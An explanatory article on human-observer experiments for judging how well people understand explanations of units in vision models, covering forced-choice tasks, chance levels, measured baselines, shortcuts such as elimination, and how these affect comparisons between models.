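# Measuring how well people understand AI explanations: human observer experiments, chance levels and comparison across models

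## What is measured, and why people are asked

A neural network that recognises images contains thousands of internal elements, each of which responds more strongly to some images than to others. Interpretability researchers try to find out what these elements respond to and to explain it in a form people can understand, usually a set of pictures. One way to test whether people understand the pictures is to give them a task they can do well only if they have understood them, and to count how often they succeed.

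Researchers first used such experiments to compare ways of explaining a network, and now also use them to compare networks. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) ranked six vision models by how well people understood what was going on inside them. Vision models are already used in clinical decision support and autonomous driving, where a user may need to know what the model is reacting to. But ranking models places greater demands on the measurement than ranking explanation methods does, because people may score differently on two models without understanding anything about either.

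### Units, features and explanations

When an image enters a network, each layer turns it into a list of numbers, called activations. A unit is the internal element a researcher chooses to explain. The simplest choice is a single neuron, which is one number in the list. In a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters over the whole image, the usual choice is a channel, meaning all the neurons that share one filter. For example, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) averages a channel's activations over all positions in the image to get the unit's response.

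A unit can also be a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each neuron. If $f(x)$ is the vector of activations for an image $x$, and $u$ is a direction of length one, the unit's response to the image is the dot product $f(x) \cdot u$. A single neuron is the case where $u$ points along one axis, as Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) set out in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*.

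The feature is the visual pattern to which the unit responds, such as a dog's eye or a yellow and black texture. Some authors, including Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also require the feature to have a causal effect on what the model does. Experiments with human observers mostly test whether people can work out what makes the unit respond, not whether the feature has this effect.

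In these experiments, an explanation is what the participant sees about the unit. The simplest kind is a set of images that strongly activate it. The researcher runs a large collection of photographs through the network, ranks them by the unit's response and shows the top few. However, features often occur together in photographs: dogs' eyes usually appear with dogs' faces, so nine photographs of dogs may not show whether a unit responds to the eye or the face. Synthetic images can help separate such features. The researcher starts from random noise, computes how each pixel would have to change to increase the unit's response, changes the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats. This typically requires extra constraints on the image, which may affect how faithfully the result shows what drives the unit. A heatmap marks, pixel by pixel, an estimate of where the feature is active in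 a photograph.

Colin and colleagues showed participants a synthetic image, nine strongly activating photographs, and a heatmap for each photograph, all together. They made the synthetic images with a method Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023). This display still shows only what activates the unit most strongly, and Zimmermann and colleagues point out that knowing a function's extremes is generally not enough to describe the whole function.

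### Why single neurons are hard to explain

For many neurons, the images that strongly activate them make no sense as a set. Klindt and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires for both cars and cats. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

The leading explanation for this is superposition. Working with small networks and artificial data, Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three things: a car as the activations (1, 0), a horse as (0, 1), and a cat as (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron responds to cars at 1 and to cats at 0.7, so the images that activate it most strongly are a mixture of the two. The diagonal direction, halfway between the two axes, responds most to cats. But a picture that contains both a car and a horse gives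 (1, 1), which on the diagonal looks like a very strong cat. This mistake is rare as long as few pictures contain both, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, names sparsity as a condition for superposition. Sparsity here means that only a small fraction of the features may be active on any one input.

Superposition in large models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can also arise in a network with enough neurons for all its features.

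If features lie along directions that match no single neuron, somebody has to find those directions, and the current tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. It is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of coefficients $z_1, \dots, z_m$, most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$, which together form the dictionary:

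$$h \approx \hat{h} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k d_k$$

In the standard version, training minimises $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many directions at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A common variant drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients. Colin and colleagues used this variant with $k = 38$ and a dictionary with ten times as many directions as the activation vector has entries. For five of their six models, that meant 7,680 directions, of which at most 38 could be active in any one image patch. Each direction then replaces the neuron as the unit to explain.

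Sparse autoencoders are trained without human judgement. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) argues that a direction can be sparse and useful for reconstruction without corresponding to anything a person would recognise. Barez and colleagues go further and warn that many of the extracted features may be illusory. Sparse autoencoders supply better candidates for explanation, but researchers still have to measure whether people understand them.

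### Performance, ratings and computed scores

Psychophysics, which dates back to Gustav Fechner's *Elemente der Psychophysik* (1860), measures perception through performance on controlled tasks. To find out how faint a tone a person can hear, a psychophysicist plays tones of different loudness and counts how many the person detects, rather than asking how well they hear. In interpretability, the explanation is part of the stimulus, and performance is how well participants use it to do something, such as pick the image that activates a unit or point to the place where a feature is active. Doshi-Velez and Kim, in a widely used classification of evaluation methods, call this human-grounded evaluation, in which people do a simplified task that stands in for a domain expert's real work.

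Good performance is evidence of understanding, but not quite the same thing. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 participants predicted the decisions of a simulated AI from heatmaps laid over time series. Some predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using.

People's ratings of how clear an explanation seems may not show how well they understand it, though ratings are easier to collect than test results. Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) asked users to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether an explanation showed them why the system had reached its answer. It kept these ratings separate from its measure of effectiveness, which was the change in how accurately users could predict the system. In an exploratory analysis, Baer and colleagues found that ratings were associated with accuracy only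 among participants whose heatmaps were fully correct. People's impressions can also mislead in comparisons between models. Colin and colleagues' participants felt most confident about the model on which they pointed least accurately.

The other cheap option is to compute a score without asking people. Much of the field does this, partly because experiments are expensive; Klindt and colleagues put the cost of one large human study at $12,000. A typical example is the Monosemanticity Score, which measures how similar a unit's most strongly activating images are to one another. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adopts it as its primary measure of interpretability for vision models. The reasoning is plausible, because nine pictures of one thing ought to be easier to understand than nine pictures of different things, but the score uses another network to measure similarity instead of human judgments.

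Researchers can check how far computed measures depart from human judgement. Klindt and colleagues replaced the participants in an earlier experiment with a computed similarity measure and compared its choices with the participants' choices. On early layers of the network, agreement reached 0.71, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The measure was less accurate on later layers, where features tend to be more abstract. Chiaburu and colleagues calculated a set of common scores for 27 combinations of sparse autoencoder, vision model and image collection, and found little relation between most of the scores. The Monosemanticity Score did not correlate with a score based on how well a language model predicts a unit's activations from a verbal explanation. They had checked this last score against human participants, though only on two units. When computed scores disagree, researchers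 need to compare them with human performance to tell which is wrong.

Even when a computed property affects how well people understand a model, some changes in it may make no difference. When Baer and colleagues reduced the correctness of their heatmaps from 100% to 70%, participants predicted less well, but a further reduction to 55% had no additional effect.

### An early psychophysical comparison

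*A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019) is an early proposal to compare interpretability methods in this way. Biessmann and Refiano took one program that classifies facial expressions and three methods that score every pixel by its importance for the program's answer: the plain gradient, layerwise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation. They used the scores to mask photographs so that only the most important pixels were visible, in ten steps from 5% to 60% of the image. Sixty-two workers on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk saw ten faces under each method, with more of the face visible at each step, and chose between "anger", "happiness" and "I don't know" 300 times each. Biessmann and Refiano recorded accuracy and reaction time, reasoning that people who grasp an explanation intuitively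 will answer correctly and quickly.

People's accuracy differed clearly between the methods. It was highest with guided backpropagation and lowest with the plain gradient, and the gap was widest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. The program itself was then scored on the same masked images, which is close to the usual test without people. Its scores gave no consistent ranking of the methods, and at some mask sizes the plain gradient scored highest.

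One weakness of the experiment as a test of understanding is that participants named the emotion on the face rather than predicting the program's answer. A mask that leaves the mouth visible will help a person see a smile whether or not the program used the mouth. The program also classified the two emotions poorly, with an accuracy of about 59%. Where it was wrong, participants who saw the guided backpropagation masks tended to agree with it more often. Biessmann and Refiano take this as a sign that intuitive explanations can lead people to repeat a machine's errors. Part of the effect may be due to these participants saying "I don't know" less often, since with only two emotions, anyone who chose the wrong one when the program was wrong gave the same answer as the program.

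The ranking of the three methods does not depend on knowing how well people would do without help. All three methods masked the same faces for the same program, so participants' unaided guesses would have been equally good for each. Unaided performance may differ between two models, because their units respond to different things. The test images therefore differ too, and some images are easier to guess about than others.

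### Chance level and baseline

The nominal chance level is the score expected from blind guessing, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. It applies only if participants have to choose one of those options. When 6% of the pixels were visible, Biessmann and Refiano's participants answered "I don't know" 1,197 times out of 1,860. At the smallest mask sizes, accuracy was as low as 20%, although choosing randomly between the two emotions would have given 50%. Later studies of single units therefore mostly used a forced choice between two images.

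The measured baseline is the score people reach when the experimenter removes the explanation or makes it uninformative. It can be well above the nominal chance level. Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants two partly covered versions of a photograph and asked which one activated a unit more. Participants who saw no explanation were right 60% of the time (±3 points), and those who saw synthetic images were right 67% of the time (±4 points). The synthetic images therefore improved accuracy by 7 points over the measured baseline. Comparing the score with the nominal 50% would overstate this gain as 17 points.

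Measuring a baseline requires extra trials. Fel and colleagues gave one group of participants no visualisations, and Hase and Bansal had users predict the system's behaviour once before seeing any explanation.

Suppose people score 80% on the units of two models, A and B, when they are given explanations, but without explanations they score 50% on A and 65% on B. The scores with explanations make the models look equally easy to understand, but the explanations added 30 points on A and only 15 on B. It isn't obvious that comparing these gains is fairer, because participants could have gained up to 50 points on A but only 35 on B. To rank the models, researchers have to choose a common reference so that the same score means the same degree of understanding on both.

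## The forced-choice task: which image activates the unit?

A forced choice between two images (a two-alternative forced choice) has a nominal chance level of 50% for any unit or model, and early comparisons of models used this as their common reference. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, built such a task for single units to compare two kinds of explanation within one network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, then used it to compare nine networks.

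### One trial, step by step

The participant sees twenty images at once. On the right are nine reference images that activate the unit most strongly, and on the left are nine that activate it most weakly. Because a unit's raw activation can be negative, "most weakly" means about as far below zero as any photograph in the collection pushes it. The images on the left are therefore informative too. For one early channel that Borowski and colleagues tested, the two sets seemed to differ in whether their stripes were horizontal or vertical.

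Two query images, which are new to the participant, appear in the middle. One activates the unit strongly and the other weakly, and the participant has to pick the one with the strong activation. In the 2023 version, the question on the screen was "Which image at the center matches the Right References better?", so people could answer it without knowing what a unit is. Borowski and colleagues told their lay participants that the images on the right were the "favorite images" of a computer program.

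Each query image has the numbers 1, 2 and 3 beside it, ranging from "not confident" to "very confident". Clicking a number records both the participant's choice of image and their confidence. A coloured frame then shows whether the choice was right. In the 2023 study nobody saw the same unit twice, so this feedback could not teach participants about a particular unit, but it may have taught them general strategies. Lay participants in Borowski and colleagues' laboratory said it had taught them such strategies.

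To test synthetic images, researchers use them in place of the eighteen reference photographs. The query images are always photographs, because researchers want to know whether people can predict how the unit responds to ordinary pictures.

### How the images are chosen

The photographs come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that many vision models are trained on. The researchers rank the photographs by the unit's response and make several different trials for each unit. If they showed everybody the top nine as references and the tenth as the query, the unit's score would depend heavily on one set of pictures.

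In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues prepared 20 trials per unit. At the strong end of the ranking, they took the top 180 photographs as candidate references and the next 20 as query images. They divided the candidates into nine groups of 20, from strongest to weakest, and gave each trial one picture from each group, so the references in every trial covered the same range of activation. They did the same at the weak end. Thirty people answered for each unit, three for each set of pictures.

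All of these images are extreme. The ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million pictures, so even rank 200 is in the top 0.02%. Borowski and colleagues used a smaller set of 50,000 pictures and, because of a programming error they report, drew the strong query image from ranks 91 to 110, which is still within the top 0.25%. They chose extreme images so that participants would perform as well as possible, to get an upper bound on how much the explanations help.

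### The score and its assumed baseline

A unit's score is the share of correct answers, so a unit scores 0.8 if 24 of 30 people choose correctly. The model's score is the average over its units. The reasoning is that someone who understands what a unit responds to can predict its response to a new image. Participants do not need to describe the pattern, so the score applies equally to a unit that responds to a dog's eye and one that responds to a texture with no name. They must choose an answer, whereas participants in Biessmann and Refiano's experiment could decline.

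Zimmermann and colleagues called this share the interpretability score and took the nominal chance level, 0.5, as its baseline. They did not measure what people would score on each of the nine models without a useful explanation.

Some evidence supported the assumption. Borowski and colleagues had included trials with no reference images, and accuracy on these was close to 50%. But they tested only one network and removed both sets of references together, so they could not tell how well participants would do with only the weakly activating images, which Colin and colleagues later tested. A low baseline in one task also does not imply a low baseline in another. In the 2021 task with partly covered photographs, people without references had scored clearly above 50%.

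### Photographs against synthetic images

Borowski and colleagues ran their experiments on GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014 that researchers had studied closely and considered unusually easy to interpret. In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks sat in a darkened room and judged 45 channels with photographs as references, with synthetic images, and with no references. They were right 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. They also felt more confident with photographs and, on correct trials, answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

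The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them lay people, and covered 80 channels. It varied the number of reference images and whether participants saw the weakly activating ones. Showing more reference images and including weakly activating ones both tended to help, especially when the references were photographs.

| Experiment and display | Correct with photographs | Correct with synthetic images |
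|---|---|---|
| First: nine strong and nine weak references | 92% (±2) | 82% (±4) |
| Second: nine strong and nine weak references | 91% (±3) | 72% (±4) |
| Second: one strong reference only | 73% (±4) | 64% (±5) |

The result surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had intended the photographs as a simple baseline for the synthetic images to beat. One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as references because the query images are photographs too. They reply that the purpose of an explanation is to show how units behave on natural inputs. The synthetic images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs. Borowski and colleagues tried to match the activations by stopping the synthesis early, but the resulting images hardly resembled meaningful features.

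For comparisons between models, the drop from 82% to 72% with synthetic images between the two experiments matters as much as the gap between the two kinds of reference. Both experiments used the same network, image-generation method and display. The participants and most of the channels were different, and the second experiment had no channels picked for being easy to interpret. When Borowski and colleagues examined expertise and hand-picking separately, lay people did about as well as experts, and hand-picked channels scored only slightly higher than random ones, so the drop is hard to attribute to a single cause. A 10-point difference between two models would be just as hard to interpret if the participants and the way of choosing units had also changed.

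Results for individual channels also show that a score depends on both the unit and the explanation. For one channel, only four of the ten participants chose correctly with synthetic references, while nine did so with photographs. For another channel, the pattern was reversed. These figures are noisy because there were only ten answers per channel, but they suggest that people can fail on a unit because of a poor explanation when a different one would have worked.

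### Nine models, one score

The laboratory experiments were too small to compare many models. In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated part of the first experiment with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and again found that photographs helped more than synthetic images. This made it reasonable to move the task online, where researchers could afford to study several networks.

The 2023 study tested whether larger models and larger datasets make single units easier to understand. There were two reasons to expect that they would. Models trained on more data make decisions that agree more closely with human ones, perhaps because they rely on the features that people use. A larger model also has more units, so it may need less superposition, and each unit would then have a clearer meaning.

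Zimmermann and colleagues chose nine models that differ in four respects:

- **Size.** The models range from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million.
- **Design.** Some of the convolutional networks are wider or deeper than others. The selection also includes vision transformers (ViTs), which split an image into patches and relate the patches to one another.
- **Training data.** ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and ViT-B each appear in two versions. One learned from about a million ImageNet pictures. The other learned from 400 million pictures with captions, by a method called CLIP.
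- **Robustness.** A further version of ResNet-50 had training that makes it resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image.

The experiment used 84 randomly chosen units from each model. For each model and kind of explanation, 63 people who had passed the attention checks did 40 trials each, giving 2,520 answers, or 30 per unit. The full dataset covers 767 units and more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, though only 76,000 responses passed every check. For the two vision transformers, the reference images were all photographs, because there was no generally accepted way to make synthetic images for transformers.

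With photographs, people were right about 80% of the time on every model. Colin and colleagues quote 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for a vision transformer. Few of the differences between pairs of models were statistically significant. People did worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, than on GoogLeNet, the oldest model in the comparison. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but people did no better on the more accurate models, or on those whose decisions were more like humans'.

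Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs on every model tested with both, as they had been on GoogLeNet. Scores also differed somewhat more between models with synthetic images. The robust ResNet-50 scored significantly higher than all the others except GoogLeNet, and scores tended to fall as classification accuracy rose.

Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that neither a larger model nor a larger dataset makes single units easier to interpret. Their evidence supports this fairly well for the task they used. The evidence is weaker for their suggestion that modern models trade interpretability for accuracy, which relies on small differences with photographs and on a trend with synthetic images in only seven models. The lack of significant differences also doesn't prove that the models are equal, because they planned the study around differences of about 10 points and could have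 missed smaller ones.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), by contrast, uses computed scores and reports that interpretability differs strongly between common pre-trained models. Vision transformers and smaller, less accurate convolutional networks usually score lower. The scores measure properties such as how clear and how similar a unit's example images are, and were checked against human judgements. They don't measure how accurately people choose between two extreme images. That accuracy may well vary less between models, because a participant can often choose correctly with only a rough impression of what the reference images have in common.

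Scores also varied widely within each model, with some units close to 100% and others near or below 50%. In the two CLIP models, later layers tended to score higher than earlier ones (rank correlations of 0.39 and 0.64), but there was no such clear pattern in the other seven. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested whether a unit is easier to understand when its activation is concentrated in one part of the image, or when it responds to few images, but neither property predicted the scores. For concentration, measured as the local contrast of a unit's activation map, the correlations were between −0.24 and 0.14.

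### Harder query images

People could score 80% with the most extreme images without understanding how a unit behaves in general. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on two models, ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, with less extreme query images. They took the strong query from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and the weak query from correspondingly less extreme points at the low end. The reference images, which serve as the explanation, stayed the same.

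Accuracy with photographs fell sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling after that. Accuracy with synthetic images was already close to chance at the 99th percentile, and Zimmermann and colleagues did not test harder settings.

The change to the 99th percentile is larger than it sounds, though they describe it as a slight increase in difficulty. In a collection of 1.28 million pictures, about 12,800 activate the unit more strongly than a picture at the 99th percentile does. In the easy task, at most about 200 activated it more strongly than the picture used. Still, pictures at the 99th percentile are far from typical, since 99 out of 100 pictures activate the unit less. If people can't predict the unit's response to these pictures, they understand only a very small part of what it does.

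One could object that the harder task was unfair. Suppose a unit responds very strongly to cars and moderately to cats. The references would all show cars, but a query from the 95th percentile might show a cat, which nobody could have predicted from the explanation. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations, which they would expect if a unit behaved differently at different strengths. They found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, and concluded that the harder queries reflect the same kind of behaviour as the easy ones. This only partly answers the objection. They show distributions for 15 units of GoogLeNet, which was not one of the two models in the difficulty experiment. A single smooth peak can also combine responses to cars and cats if the two overlap.

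The lower scores may also partly reflect difficulty in seeing the feature. The two query images are closer in activation than before, and the feature may be smaller or fainter in the more strongly activating image, so even somebody who knew exactly what the unit responds to could make more mistakes. The experiment shows that performance depends heavily on the choice of query images, but it does not separate this difficulty from poor understanding of the unit.

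### Matching difficulty across models

An interpretability score therefore applies only to a particular task at a particular difficulty. If people score 80% on one model with extreme query images and 65% on another with images from the 99th percentile, we can't tell which model they understand better, because they might also have scored 65% on the first model with the harder images.

Zimmermann and colleagues used the same rule for every model in their main experiment, which removes this mismatch but does not guarantee that the task is equally hard for every unit. Suppose two units' strongest photographs both reach an activation of 10, but at the 99th percentile the first unit still reaches 7 while the second reaches only 3. The second unit's query image probably shows the feature much less clearly, although both images have the same rank. If one model has many units of the first kind and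 another has many of the second, people will score higher on the first model even if the explanations are equally good.

Researchers also can't predict a unit's score on a hard task from its score on an easy one. Accuracy fell for almost every unit as the queries became harder, but the size of the fall had little to do with the unit's score on the easy task. Some units that people had seemed to understand well lost much of their score, while others kept it. (By mistake, only 63 of the 80 units were the same at all levels of difficulty, but accuracy also fell rapidly among those 63.) The ranking of units can therefore change with difficulty, and the ranking of models might too. The finding that nine models are about equally interpretable comes from the easy task alone. The difficulty experiment covered two of them, which share the same architecture, so it is unknown whether the other seven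 would still score about the same as those two on harder images.

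## How people beat chance without understanding the feature

In the forced-choice task, the nine weakly activating images show participants what the unit does not respond to, so they can choose the right query image without knowing what it does respond to. If this works more often on one model than on another, the nominal 50% chance level is the wrong baseline for comparing the two.

### Ruling out the wrong image

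Colin and colleagues give the example of a unit whose weakly activating images show corn, while its strongly activating images share a feature that is hard to put into words. A participant can still see that the unit does not detect corn, reject the query image that matches the corn images, and choose the other one.

Elimination works because researchers draw the weak query image from the same end of the ranking as the weakly activating references. If the unit's weakest images mostly show one kind of thing, the weak query image will probably show it too. The participant only has to notice which query image looks more like the weak references on the left side of the screen and choose the other. That answer counts as correct and raises the unit's score.

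Participants may also learn from the feedback after each trial to pick the image that looks less like the ones on the left. This rule works for any unit with a consistent set of weak images, so someone could discover it over 40 trials without understanding any of the units.

How much the rule helps depends on the unit. It works well if all nine weakly activating images show, for example, corn, but badly if they show nine unrelated things. The share of units of each kind may differ between models.

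### Accuracy with uninformative references

Colin and colleagues ran a control experiment to test how well people score without useful references. They used two of the nine models from the 2023 comparison, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, and replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the ranking, around the 25,000th of 50,000. These images carry little or no information about what the unit responds to, so people should have scored 50% if the task measured only understanding of the unit.

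On ResNet-50, 62 participants answered correctly in 60.0% of 2,480 trials (95% interval 58.1–62.0%). On ViT-B/32, 46 participants answered correctly in 53.6% of 1,840 trials (51.3–55.9%). Borowski and colleagues found accuracy close to 50% when participants saw only the two query images. They tested a different network, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that most of the accuracy above 50% on ResNet-50 comes from the weakly activating references.

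A simple model gives a rough estimate of how often people used the shortcut. Suppose participants answer correctly whenever they can rule out one image, and guess otherwise. If elimination works in a share $e$ of the trials, accuracy is $0.5 + 0.5e$. Elimination would then have worked in 20% of the trials on ResNet-50, where accuracy was 60.0%, and in about 7% on ViT-B/32, where it was 53.6%.

The 95% intervals are too narrow, however. They match what a binomial calculation gives if all the answers are independent, but each participant gave 40 answers. Some people will have spotted the shortcut and used it throughout, while others never noticed it, so two answers from the same person are probably more alike than two answers from different people. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

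$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of answers per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. With $m = 40$, even a weak correlation of 0.05 nearly triples the variance and makes the intervals 1.7 times as wide. The interval for ResNet-50 becomes 56.7–63.3%, still clearly above chance. The interval for ViT-B/32 becomes 49.7–57.5%, which includes 50%.

For comparing models, the difference between the two baselines matters more than whether each one exceeds 50%. The difference is 6.4 points. With the same correlation of 0.05, its interval runs from about 1 to 12 points, and at a correlation of about 0.09 it would no longer be statistically significant. Answers about the same unit may also be similar, which would widen the intervals further. The evidence that the baselines differ is therefore fairly good, but it is weaker than the published intervals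 suggest and comes from a single pair of models. A difference this large is still a problem for the 2023 comparison, because these two models' scores were only 3 points apart and subtracting the baselines reverses their order.

### Guessing from the query images alone

People can also beat chance without any references if the query images give a hint. Zimmermann and colleagues found this in their 2021 experiment, where participants chose between two versions of a photograph, each partly covered by a plain square 40% as wide as the image. The square was placed where it reduced the unit's activation most in one version and least in the other.

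The experiment had five groups of 50 participants. The group with no references answered correctly 60% of the time, and the group with nine synthetic images did so 67% of the time (68% in the abstract). The other three groups saw nine strongly activating photographs, a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. All three scored between 66% and 67%.

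People could reach 60% with no references by assuming that the unit responds to objects, since the network was trained to recognise them. If one square covers a bird's head and the other covers a patch of sky, the head is the better guess. Zimmermann and colleagues found that choosing the version that leaves the main object more visible was right 63% of the time, as was choosing the version whose square hides the area with less contrast. Participants with explanations did at most about 4 percentage points better than these simple rules.

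Even that small advantage depends on how one scores the main-object rule. Three of the researchers judged by hand which version left the main object more visible, and the 63% is the average of their separate results. When they combined their judgments by majority vote, the rule reached 70%, more than participants achieved with any explanation. This shows how much of the task people can solve by looking at the photograph and ignoring the unit, although comparing the 70% with single participants is unfair because a majority vote evens out individual mistakes.

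This baseline could also differ between models. The main-object rule works if most units respond to something in the main object. It would fail more often on a model with many units that respond to backgrounds, so people without explanations would score lower. Zimmermann and colleagues tested only GoogLeNet, so we can't assume their 60% baseline holds for other networks. The rule doesn't help people choose between two unrelated photographs, which may be why people without references scored close to chance in Borowski and colleagues' task.

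### Matching the categories

A related shortcut also uses the strongly activating images. If a unit responds to fish scales, the photographs that activate it most will show fish, and those that activate it least may show dogs. Someone who notices only that there are fish on the right and dogs on the left will choose the query image with the fish without needing to notice the scales.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, call this a semantic confound and tried to control for it on ResNet-50. They took the ImageNet labels of the strongly activating references and searched the 400 images that activated the unit least for nine with the same labels. When they found too few, they broadened the labels by as many as four steps in WordNet, a database that arranges words from narrow categories to broader ones. In the fish example, the left side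 would now also show fish, but ones that hardly activate the unit. They left out the one unit of 80 for which they could not find enough matches.

They ran the experiment with and without this matching, on different participants. With matching, accuracy on single neurons fell from 78.8% (±1.5) to 76.2% (±1.6), and accuracy on directions from a learned dictionary rose from 83.5% (±1.4) to 85.1% (±1.4). The 2.6-point fall is only just larger than chance variation between two groups would explain, and the 1.6-point rise is within that variation.

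The shortcut may matter more than these small changes suggest. Elimination adds less to a score when people also have a useful explanation, because they would have got some of the trials it solves right anyway. Suppose again that elimination works in 20% of the trials on ResNet-50, independently of whether the participant understands the unit. An accuracy of 78.8% then means that people understood the unit in 47% of the trials. Without elimination they would score $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.47$, or about 73.5%. Removing the shortcut completely would therefore lower accuracy by about 5 points at most, and the matched images lowered it by about half of that.

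This calculation is rough, but it fits what Colin and colleagues judged after looking through the trials by hand, which was that the control had only partly succeeded. One likely reason is that two sets of images can share a broad category and still look different. Matching the references also does not stop people from using the query images. If one query image shows a fish and the other a dog, the fish is still the obvious choice after nine fish on the right.

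Matching may also have improved the explanations. A participant can learn more about the pattern by comparing nine fish that have it with nine fish that don't than by comparing nine fish with nine dogs. This could offset the loss of the shortcut and might explain why accuracy on the dictionary directions did not fall.

### What each control isolates

These experiments use different controls, and each one answers a different question about the score.

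| Control | What participants see | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Only the query images | Everything that having an explanation adds |
| Uninformative explanation | The usual display, with middling images in place of the strongly activating ones | What the strongly activating images add to the other cues on the screen |
| Placebo explanation | Something that looks like a good explanation but has nothing to do with the unit | What the content of the explanation adds, apart from the effect of being given one |
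| Matched distractors | The real explanation, with weakly activating images from the same categories | How far the score depends on telling categories apart |

Removing the explanation is the simplest control, but it tends to change other things too. In the 2021 experiment, participants with references had to repeat a block of practice trials, with feedback, until they got every trial right. Participants without references did not have to, since their trials had no obvious right answer. They finished the experiment in about three and a half minutes on average, while the other groups took more than six and a half. Some of the 7-point difference between the groups may therefore come from practice and effort.

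In the forced-choice task, this control also removes the weakly activating images, so researchers can't measure the shortcut those images provide. An uninformative explanation keeps those images, which makes it the better baseline for comparing models on this task. However, people may behave differently when they have a real explanation. When the nine photographs on the right are unrelated, some participants will turn to the left side sooner than they otherwise would, and others will give up and guess. The 60.0% on ResNet-50 could therefore be too high or too low.

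A placebo explanation is meant to keep participants working as usual. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter used one in a 2020 experiment. In the forced-choice task, a placebo could be the nine strongest images of a different unit. Participants would see a clear pattern and look for it in the query images, so greater effort or confidence would be unlikely to explain a better score with the real references. However, a placebo can mislead. Someone searching for wheels may overlook the corn and score lower than they would with nine unrelated photographs. Two laboratories could therefore report different baselines for the same model because one used a placebo and the other used middling images.

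Matched distractors only show how much accuracy changes when one shortcut becomes harder to use. They do not give a baseline, because participants still have the real explanation. Researchers could combine them with uninformative references to test whether matching removes the elimination shortcut, which would be more direct than reading through the trials. A score of 50% rather than 57% would show that the matching had removed it.

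### When random guessing is the comparison

Some experimenters have good reasons to compare with random guessing. In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues showed people a photograph of a bird and four predictions of its species, with the names hidden. Each prediction came with an explanation, such as a heatmap, and participants had to say which prediction was correct. The researchers compared participants' accuracy with the 25% expected from guessing. They saw no need for a group without explanations, because with the names hidden that group would have had no relevant information.

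With heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a widely used method, participants found the correct species in 71.2% of cases where the model had been right, but only 26.4% where it had been wrong. The 25% chance level is a sound estimate of what people would score with no explanation, but it does little to explain how they reached 71.2%. Kim and colleagues suggest that explanations of correct predictions may look more coherent and convincing. If so, participants could pick the most coherent-looking heatmap without understanding how the model had arrived at its answer. Testing a group without explanations would not reveal this, because that group would not see the heatmaps.

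A comparison with chance can mislead when people answer yes or no. In another task in the same study, participants saw one prediction at a time and judged whether it was correct, so guessing would be right half the time. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions, which looks well above chance, but they also accepted 67.2% of the incorrect ones. Most of their apparent success came from a tendency to say yes. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, they would be right only 52.6% of the time.

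### The same problem without people

Scores from automated tests can have the same flaw. To evaluate explanations of features in language models, researchers often use a program that reads a verbal explanation and predicts which words of a passage activate the feature. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, trained a small program of this kind on stored passages for 360 features of the language model GPT-2 small. On 100 other features, its predictions correlated with the real activity at 0.526. When Chen trained the same program with the explanations left blank, the correlation was still 0.438, or 83% as high. This is likely because of how the passages had been cut. In a sample of 500 features, activity peaked exactly in the middle of 91.3% of the passages in which the feature was active, so a program can do well by guessing the middle word. When Chen tested the program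 trained with explanations on longer passages cut at random places, its correlation fell to 0.193. It is less clear that the flaw has distorted comparisons between features. Chen scored 49 features on both kinds of passage with a commercial program and could not show that the position of the peak had changed their ranking.

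## Four ways to correct a score for chance

After measuring how well people do without a useful explanation, researchers still have to choose how to correct the score for that baseline. Subtracting the baseline puts the vision transformer ViT-B/32 ahead of ResNet-50, as Colin and colleagues point out. A different correction, just as common in other fields, gives the two models nearly equal scores.

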